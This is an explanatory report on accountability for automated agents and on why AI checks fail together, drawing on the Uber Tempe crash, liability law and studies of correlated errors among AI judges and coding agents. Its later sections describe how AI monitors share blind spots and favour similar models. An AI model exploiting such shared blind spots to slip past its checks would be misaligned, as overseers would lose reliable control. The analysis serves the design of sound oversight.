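In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The person protects the system by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

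One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Yet the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the reading operators used instead was misleading. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a pipe, and the repair of that pipe set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the public story left out the mistakes of nearly everyone else.

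The best-known recent case is harder to judge. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that the show was only playing beside her and that she was reading work messages on a second phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

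The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concludes that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez could have looked up and braked, so she doesn't fit Elish's definition neatly.

But the driver had no say in how much depended on her watching the road. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the driver once a crash was unavoidable. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the companies considered the two systems incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its braking avoided the collision in 17, although the simulation assumed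 that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in the car.

The NTSB regards prolonged distraction as a typical effect of relying on automation, and Uber had good reason to expect it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers reviewed some of the video footage of its drivers and caught 18 people breaking the rule against using phones. But managers seldom checked footage unless someone had already reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed footage of Vasquez.

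Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled quickly with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company, quoted in ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. Vasquez's conviction may well have been fair, but it is much harder to see why she alone faced a criminal charge.

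Companies can look for crumple zones before an accident by writing down, for each failure they fear, who would be blamed and who could have prevented it. If a clerk would be blamed for some of these failures but could have prevented none of them, the company should change the clerk's job or stop calling it oversight.

### Owners who gain from a running agent

Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations also had those duties. This made the same person responsible for running the tests and for judging whether they were safe enough to run.

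This kind of conflict can affect a decision to stop an agent. Suppose Hallam thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the payment agent has started paying a fraudster. If it has, leaving it on over the weekend will cost the company £200,000. Halting it will cost £5,000 in late fees. The company's expected loss from leaving the agent on is £20,000, so the company should halt it. But halting it would cost Hallam a £1,000 bonus for certain, while a fraud would cost her £4,000 in pay. Her expected loss from leaving it on is only £400, so she is financially better off letting it run.

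The board could fix this by raising the penalty above £10,000, but an owner facing that might start halting the agent at every odd invoice. Removing the bonus is simpler, because she then loses nothing by halting and even a small penalty is enough. Hallam is presumably less selfish than assumed here, but a bonus may still influence whether she puts the chance of fraud at one in ten or one in a hundred.

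Rosenbacke and colleagues see a similar pressure on AI developers. They cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic agreed to computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments of that size would make a long pause extremely expensive, whoever had the authority to order it.

### Does a named owner become a scapegoat?

The Tempe case is also the best argument against naming owners. After an accident, a company could dismiss the owner named in its agent register, announce that it had dealt with the problem and change nothing else. Naming an owner might even protect the executives who set the budget and deadlines.

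Rosenbacke and colleagues partly answer the scapegoat objection. They want reviews to judge the decision rather than its outcome, and to examine the institutional conditions behind it. Naming an owner is meant to prevent committees from obscuring who is responsible, but the record should also preserve everyone else's part in the decision. The owner must also be senior enough to be meaningfully accountable. At Uber, a record like this would have shown who approved the braking design and who removed the second employee, along with the evidence they had and any objections. Vasquez would have owned neither decision. The objection is therefore much stronger against a register of names alone than against one backed by decision records.

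It is hard, however, for reviewers to judge the process fairly when they know that someone died. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same decision as worse if they learn that it turned out badly. A company could reduce this bias by giving some reviewers the record with the outcome removed. It would still matter who wrote the record, since executives who want a scapegoat can leave out their own decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that a complex failure can't always be traced to one person. Holding an owner accountable is therefore easier to defend if the company is also liable.

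### Who should pay for the harm

Individual accountability is useful because it can influence Hallam while she is still deciding whether to stop the agent, but it is a poor way to compensate anyone because she doesn't have £200,000.

A company usually does. It also chose the agent, set its limits and profits from its work, so it is well placed to make the agent safer. Company liability also spares victims the problem of many hands. Moffatt never had to find out who had configured the chatbot, and Air Canada could settle that internally or with its suppliers. But liability prevents harm only if it leads the company to add controls beforehand, as DeBardeleben warned, and a rich company may treat the occasional payout as a cost of business. Victims may also struggle to prove their case against a company that holds all the evidence. The European Union proposed an AI Liability Directive to make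 such claims easier but has since withdrawn it, which Medsker and Virmani describe as part of a wider regulatory retreat.

Liability is least effective at deterring companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a start-up with £1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing £50 million of harm. The expected harm is £500,000 a year. But the start-up can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is £10,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. The economist Steven Shavell called this the *judgment-proof problem* in 1986.

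Compulsory insurance is a direct remedy. An insurer that had to cover the full £50 million would charge at least £500,000 a year and could offer a discount for better controls. Insurance can also pay victims before anyone has settled who was at fault. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a car injures someone while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Insurance can even cover harm that was nobody's fault, as in Matthias's responsibility gap. But the risk from agents is hard to price, because insurers have short loss records for them, an update can make those records obsolete, and a fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. A company with generous cover may also become careless unless the insurer inspects its controls.

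The most radical proposal is to make the agent itself a legal person. Companies are already legal persons, although they cannot feel or be imprisoned. If an agent could own money and carry insurance, the people it harmed would have one obvious defendant, however many firms had helped to build it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". The following year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the idea.

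Whoever funds the agent will want to provide as little money as possible. If Hallam's company gave the payment agent a fund of £10,000 and the law limited liability to that amount, the victims of a £200,000 fraud would be £190,000 short. Companies could then legitimately set up a business around the argument that failed for Air Canada. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a large enough fund or full insurance, but they could require the same of the company without making the agent a person.

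## Why checks with shared weaknesses fail together

Ruth Hallam can only answer for bad payments that somebody finds. So the company adds a second AI model, which reads each payment order before the bank receives it and blocks any that look wrong. In tests, the agent gets 3.9% of payments wrong, and the new check misses 10.5% of the faults auditors plant at random. Eleven of the day's 600 payments could easily be bad and still get through, even though both test results are correct. Multiplying the two figures gives only about 0.41%, or two or three payments.

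### The covariance term

Multiplying the averages ignores how much invoices differ. Let b(x) be the chance that the agent makes a fault on invoice x, and t(x) the chance that the check misses that fault. If the agent and the check make their mistakes independently on any given invoice, the chance of a fault that escapes is b(x) · t(x). The escape rate is the average of this product over all the invoices the company receives, written E[b · t]. Covariance is, by definition, the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so

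escape rate = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem applies this equation to AI systems that check each other. The first term is the company's 0.41%. The second term is positive when the invoices that confuse the agent also tend to confuse the check.

Here is a case where they do. One invoice in ten is odd in some way, perhaps a poor scan or an unfamiliar format.

| | Ordinary invoices | Odd invoices | All invoices |
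|---|---|---|---|
| Share of invoices | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Agent makes a fault | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Check misses the fault | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Fault occurs and escapes | 0.05% | 18% | 1.845% |

The true escape rate is 1.845%, or about eleven bad payments a day, nearly all from the odd invoices. Ghanem divides the true rate by the rate expected if the checks were independent and calls the result the *coincident-failure ratio* (R). Here R is 1.845 / 0.4095, or about 4.5. A value of 1 indicates independence, and a value below 1 means the pair does better than independent checks would.

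The table also suggests a remedy, which is to have a clerk review only the unusual invoices. At a minute each, she can't review 600 a day, but she can review the 60 unusual ones in an hour.

### Why separate construction isn't enough

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such versions would tend to fail together even if the teams had worked entirely separately.

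They illustrated the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time, so if they were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The actual figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26%, because the same condition affects both coins, even though neither influences the other. The extra percentage point is the variance of the probability of tails across the two conditions.

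If every version comes from the same population of programmers, b and t are the same function, so their covariance is that function's variance, which can't be negative. The versions then fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Hardware has the same problem. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, 10% of conditions stop every pump and the rest stop none. The second pump then adds no protection, because both fail together 10% of the time instead of the 1% expected if they failed independently.

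A poor scan is hard for any reader, so some covariance between the errors of the payment agent and its check is almost inevitable. Ghanem argues that AI systems can share other sources of error too. If two models learned from similar text, they may classify similar invoices as normal, and the check will be least likely to flag the mistakes the agent tends to make. Buying the check from another vendor may not help much, because vendors train on overlapping public data. The agent and the check may also rely on the same tools and documents. Ghanem offers this as a hypothesis about whole chains of AI systems, though measurements of pairs of models are consistent with it.

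A second check can still help even if it shares weaknesses with the first. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), groups of three versions voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups were still less reliable than some single versions. An average over many possible pairs or groups is a poor guide to the particular one a company has bought, so the company has to measure that one.

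### Checks with different weaknesses

The covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods. They showed that when the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the versions can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

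For the payment agent, such a check might compare each invoice with the supplier's earlier ones. Odd invoices stand out, so it misses only 6% of the faults on those, compared with 11% of the faults on ordinary invoices. Its average miss rate is 10.5%, the same as the AI check's, so it would look no better in a simple test. But the escape rate is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.06, or about 0.28%, and R is about 0.7. The company would see fewer than two bad payments a day, compared with eleven under the AI check.

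The difference is even larger if the company uses two checks. Running the AI check twice, with fresh randomness each time, cuts the escape rate only from 1.845% to 1.08%, because the second run tends to miss the same odd invoices. Running the AI check and the history check once each cuts it to about 0.11%, provided their errors are independent within each type of invoice.

An experiment in railway signalling provides evidence that real methods can complement each other in this way. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs. Some students searched for the faults by reading the code and others by testing the running program. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) analysed the results in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers, while another escaped 81% of the readers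 but only 28% of the testers.

Both of those faults were in the second program, where the covariance was negative. From the individual results, the researchers calculated that one reader and one tester would together miss 17.9% of its faults, compared with 21.7% if their misses were independent. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, and the pair would miss 19.9%, compared with 19.4% under independence. In both programs a mixed pair would miss fewer faults than two readers or two testers. Each program had only eight faults, but the change of sign suggests that two methods can complement each other on one task and not on the next.

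A deterministic check can differ from an AI agent even more. A rule that money may go only to accounts on file doesn't depend on what any model has learned about normal invoices. Ghanem argues that such checks are weak in coverage, not independence. The rule catches every payment to an unlisted account, so t(x) is 0 for that fault, but it misses a second payment to the right supplier for the same invoice, where t(x) is 1. It also doesn't detect errors in the list. If a fraudster gets an account onto the approved list, the agent, the AI check and the rule may all pass the payment because they all rely on that list.

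### When two checks accept the same bad payment

Once a company has two checks, it needs to know how often both will accept the same bad payment. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same claims. For a bad payment, the false claim is "this payment is correct". If the checks wrongly accept such claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

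both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

This expression has the same structure as the escape-rate equation. The first term is the value expected if errors are independent, and the second is a covariance, equal to the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. ρ differs from R, since independent errors give ρ = 0 but R = 1.

The error rates alone limit the answer to a range:

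max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ both accept ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

If one check accepts 10% of bad payments and another accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent. At worst, both accept 5%, because the weaker check also misses every bad payment that the better one misses. Testing each check separately wouldn't reveal this tenfold difference. A moderate correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5%, roughly five times the rate for independent errors. The correlation can't exceed about 0.69 in this example, because checks with different error rates can't make exactly the same mistakes.

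### What a panel of checks is worth

A company might hope to solve the problem by adding more checks and averaging their scores or counting their votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the value of such a panel with a formula from survey statistics. If k checks have an average correlation of φ between each pair's errors, then

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

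*Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains that averaging k equally correlated errors reduces their variance to a fraction φ + (1 − φ)/k of the original, where φ is the correlation between any two errors. For n independent errors, the fraction is 1/n. Setting the two fractions equal and solving for n gives the formula for the effective number.

| Number of checks | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.4 | φ = 0.9 |
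|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Ceiling, 1/φ | 10 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Five checks with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more checks with the same correlation can't raise that number above 2.5. The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated. Kohli tested this assumption on a panel of AI judges, using a second method that doesn't need it, and got almost the same answer. The effective number of independent checks applies to averages and votes. It doesn't give the rate at which bad payments get through a system in which any one check can block them.

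Adding voters can do harm on inputs where more than half of all versions would fail, a case Eckhardt and Lee considered. For example, if each of five checks has a 60% chance of accepting a certain kind of forgery, and they err independently on it, the majority accepts it about 68% of the time. Letting any single check block a payment avoids this particular problem.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

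A large panel can also look more reliable than it is, because its verdicts can be much steadier than a single evaluator's but almost as biased. In an example in *Decision System Engineering*, twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would, while their random error falls to 0.29 of a single evaluator's.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that when all the judges share an error, they disagree little even though the risk is high, while unrelated errors can produce a lot of disagreement and little risk. The paper shows that scores and disagreements can't identify a shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions.

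Suppose both of the company's checks approve the same 580 payments on Monday. All 580 may be good, or eleven may be going to a fraudster. The verdicts are the same either way, so the company can't find out which is true through any statistical analysis of them. Disagreement is more useful, because if one check approves a payment and the other rejects it, one of them must be wrong.

Some shared errors, however, can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both has made an error, whichever claim is true. In their illustration, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In six of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the contradiction exposes the shared error. In the other four, both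 reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. The company could ask its checks whether an invoice matches the delivery note and, separately, whether it fails to match. But this test finds the fewest errors in checks that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a company would most like to use.

### Measuring shared failure with planted faults

The company therefore needs cases where it already knows the answer. Ghanem proposes a test set containing known faults from the agent under test, known faults from a separate source, and similar cases with no fault. If the check misses the agent's faults more often than those from the separate source, the check and the agent are failing together. R is the miss rate for the agent's faults divided by the miss rate for the separate source's faults.

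Internal audit could run this test in three steps.

1. It writes 200 bad payment orders of its own, spread at random across all types of invoice, and mixes them with good ones in a copy of the system that can't reach the bank. The check misses 21, or 10.5%.
2. It investigates a random sample of the agent's real work, telephoning suppliers where necessary, until it has found 100 faults. At a fault rate of 3.9%, this means investigating about 2,560 payments.
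3. It puts those 100 faults through the check, which misses 47. R is therefore 47% divided by 10.5%, or about 4.5.

The second step is expensive but unavoidable, because the agent's own faults are the ones that matter. Even then, sampling error leaves a plausible range for the true value of R of about 3 to 7. The company's existing test set of 40 faulty invoices would be far too small. If the check missed four of them, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

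R also depends on where auditors plant the faults. If they plant faults only on odd invoices, the check misses 60%, and R falls to about 0.8. The pair then appears better than independent, even though just as many bad payments escape. Auditors should therefore report the escape rate alongside R. Ghanem also recommends calculating R separately for each class of fault, because a check may be independent of the agent on duplicate invoices but share its weakness on forged ones.

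The company has to repeat the test whenever either model changes. It should also keep the planted faults secret and replace them regularly, since a model tuned to catch them will score well without catching much else.

### An accurate check or an independent one

A second check needs to be accurate as well as independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn that a pair that includes a very different but much weaker version can be less reliable than two versions built by the better method. The joint-error formula shows how this trade-off works. Suppose the company's existing check misses 10% of bad payments, and the company is choosing a second check.

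| Second check misses | Correlation with the first, ρ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% |
| 20% | 0 | 2.0% |

A second check that misses a fifth of bad payments, fully independently of the first check, is better than one that misses a twentieth but whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the first check's. The advantage disappears if the weaker check's misses have a correlation of even 0.1 with the first check's. A company that buys a mediocre check because it seems independent should therefore test whether it is.

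Gorbett and colleagues found that accuracy mattered more than correlation in their experiments. Using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, instead of the models' stated answers, reduced the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all the improvement came from the independence term, p₁p₂, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term barely changed.

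That result probably depends on how often the models were wrong. An independence term of 5.4% corresponds to two checks that each accept nearly a quarter of false claims, so there was plenty of room to improve accuracy. If two checks each miss 30% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 15.3% of faults will get past both, compared with 9% if the checks were independent. If each misses only 1%, about 0.31% will get past both, compared with 0.01%. Correlation therefore causes a larger share of the faults that both checks miss as the checks become more accurate, so a company that already has a good check should usually look for a different kind of check next.

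The formula leaves out false alarms, which add up faster when checks are independent. If each of two checks wrongly blocks 2% of good payments, and either can block a payment alone, independent checks will together block nearly 4%. The clerk would then have to release about 23 good payments a day, compared with about 12 if both checks always blocked the same ones.

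## How often AI checkers make the same mistakes

A company that adds an AI check to its payment agent needs to know how many of the agent's bad payments the check will miss. Nobody appears to have published that figure for payment agents. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on how often separately written programs fail on the same input, and how often different AI models give the same wrong verdict. Errors usually overlap far more than they would by chance, but combining different models still often helps.

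### Students and coding agents

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar data, tests it against 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to qualify. The 27 programs that qualified then ran a million more tests, and a program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference version.

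Most of the programs, 23 in all, were right on more than 99.9% of tests, and six of those never failed. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found affected programs from both universities, so the students' shared classrooms don't explain the overlap. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is 0. One of the resulting programs failed 231 tests, including all 37 that another failed. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry rather than the specification, because they had used an earlier experiment to remove its ambiguities.

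Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had tested one small application and concluded only that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, which does not mean that extra versions are useless.

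Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested AI coding agents on the same specification. Each of 69 combinations of agent product, model and programming language had one attempt, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests.

| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
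| Failures of the worst program, per million tests | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more should fail if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Tests on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs failed together nearly four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with ten times for the students' programs. But the overlap was much greater within each programming language. At least two of the 17 Rust programs failed on 419 of the tests. Independent failures would have produced about five such tests.

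Using a different agent product made matching failures only somewhat less common. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different products and 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same product.

One geometric shortcut caused most of the overlap. Two of the 15 conditions require finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle.

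Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 groups of three programs, with each group deciding by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this strong evidence that the method is useful. However, the worst program produced more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members had used the same shortcut.

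The experiment covers one specification and has only one program for each combination of product, model and language, so a repeat would give somewhat different counts. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, the researchers found that about 66% of pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share was about 72%.

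Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement it would have produced if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference. A company that runs one model twice with differently worded instructions probably gains little from the second check.

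Programs may also have more in common than the overlap in their failures suggests. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs to find out what had gone wrong. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most relied on the same mistaken shortcut. Similarly, two checks that seem to miss different bad payments this month may share a weakness that could cause both to fail on next month's invoices.

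The estimate of chance overlap assumes that every test is equally hard, so some of the overlap above chance comes from difficult tests rather than similarity between the models. The distinction matters for explaining why models fail together, but it matters less to the company, because a bad payment goes through if both the agent and the check get it wrong, whatever the reason.

### Nine judges worth two votes

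Checking somebody else's work is a little different from doing the same job. Kohli tested nine AI models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, a judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The task had 1,000 such pairs, and the right answer for each was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

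The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Kohli repeated the test on a second collection of sentence pairs, on a task where the judge chooses which of two explanations fits a story better, and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two AI responses.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel's accuracy if independent |
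|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (main set) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (second set) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choice of explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choice of AI response | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel's lead of 0.2 points on the main set is too small to be meaningful. On the other tasks, the company would have done better to use the best judge alone, though it would first have needed labelled cases to identify it. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely improved the panel.

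All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 main items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. So nine approvals of the same invoice would be weaker evidence than most managers would assume.

Judges from different companies still tended to make the same mistakes. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from two companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering had a similar effect, presumably because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

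There are two good reasons not to apply these figures directly to the payment agent. First, the models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are out of date. Second, the "right" answer to some items is only what a narrow majority of people preferred, so what counts as a shared error might be a reasonable opinion that several judges hold. Kohli's results partly answer the second objection, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

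*SynthAVE*, an Amazon study by Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), found almost as much overlap between judges, but its panel was considerably more useful. The judges checked whether a product's description supports a stated attribute, such as its colour. Seven models, each with three prompts, made up 21 judges, whose votes were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The whole panel agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better. Three judges from different model families reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

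Some of that accuracy is built into the method, because Scarinci and colleagues automatically accepted most labels on which the panel agreed with the system that had generated the data. An expert decided the cases where the panel and the system disagreed. But the expert also rechecked 100 accepted labels on which all 21 judges had agreed, and overturned none. The true error rate among such labels could still be as high as 3%, which is well below Kohli's 9.1%.

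The difference probably lies in the task. It is easier to tell whether a description mentions a silver finish than whether one sentence implies another. Checking payments involves both kinds of question. Whether the quantity on an invoice matches the delivery note has a clear answer, but checkers could more easily make the same mistake when judging whether a supplier's reason for changing banks is plausible.

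### Judges that favour similar models

Earlier research found that AI models rate their own output too generously, a bias known as *self-preference*. The obvious remedy is to have a different model judge the output. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether that is enough.

In one study, 39 models answered 8,707 difficult questions in their own words, and nine judges marked the answers without an answer key. The models also took a multiple-choice version of the same questions, which showed how accurate each model actually was and how closely its answers resembled each judge's, beyond what their accuracy would explain.

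All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This held after Goel and colleagues accounted for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, the largest Qwen judge, from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from a large Llama model made by Meta. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

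Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used an AI judge's own answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge therefore marked a wrong answer right if it had given the same one. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. If the company upgrades its payment agent but keeps an old check, the check may raise new false alarms on payments it would have got wrong itself.

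Kim and colleagues also measured how often models share a wrong answer. In one set of results, 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger set covering 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% for random choices.

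Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar mistakes, but products from different companies may also use the same model. On the questions that both got wrong, a model from Google and one from the software firm Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A company that chooses a checker from another vendor should ask which model it is based on, and test the answer by comparing the checker's mistakes with those of the AI it checks.

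### Are better models more alike?

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in multiple-choice answers and in a task rating job applicants. Goel and colleagues worry that as mistakes become harder to spot, people are likely to rely more on AI checks, just when those checks may be more likely to share the mistakes.

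Nogueira and colleagues found something different in computer code. Their strongest models failed in more distinctive ways, while weaker ones tended to fail together.

These results may be compatible. A weak model that guesses at multiple-choice questions will scatter its wrong answers across the options, whereas a strong model is more likely to be wrong only when one option is especially misleading. In the programming contests, the weak models shared crude errors, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with that fault, and the strongest models avoided it. The studies also measured different things. Two programs can fail the same test with different outputs, while Kim and colleagues looked for identical wrong answers. Assuming either trend holds for a payment check without measuring it would be unwise.

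There is some encouraging evidence that newer models make mostly different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models judge whether agents' work met a list of written requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The paper concludes that the judges' individual habits explain their errors better than the difficulty of the requirements does.

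Low overlap doesn't establish independence, though. If overlap is the number of items both judges got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, two independent judges that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%. With error rates of 10%, they would overlap by about 5%. An overlap of 16.1% could therefore be roughly what chance predicts or three times as much, depending on how accurate the judges are.

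The judges also differed in strictness. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. A strict judge's mistakes are mostly rejections of good work, while a lenient judge's are mostly acceptances of bad work, and these two kinds of mistake can't occur on the same item. Two judges can therefore share few mistakes overall even if the lenient one also accepts all of the few bad items the strict one accepts. For the payment agent, the most important figure is how many bad payments both checks accept.

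### What a different family is worth

Gorbett and colleagues measured something close to that figure. They compared pairs of models from a set of 15 openly available models in five families, and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

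With a second way of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims that both checkers accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors in these experiments, so a moderate fall in correlation could not reduce them much.

The comparison was slightly unfair to mixed pairs because two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixed pairs did about one percentage point better under one method and no better under the other.

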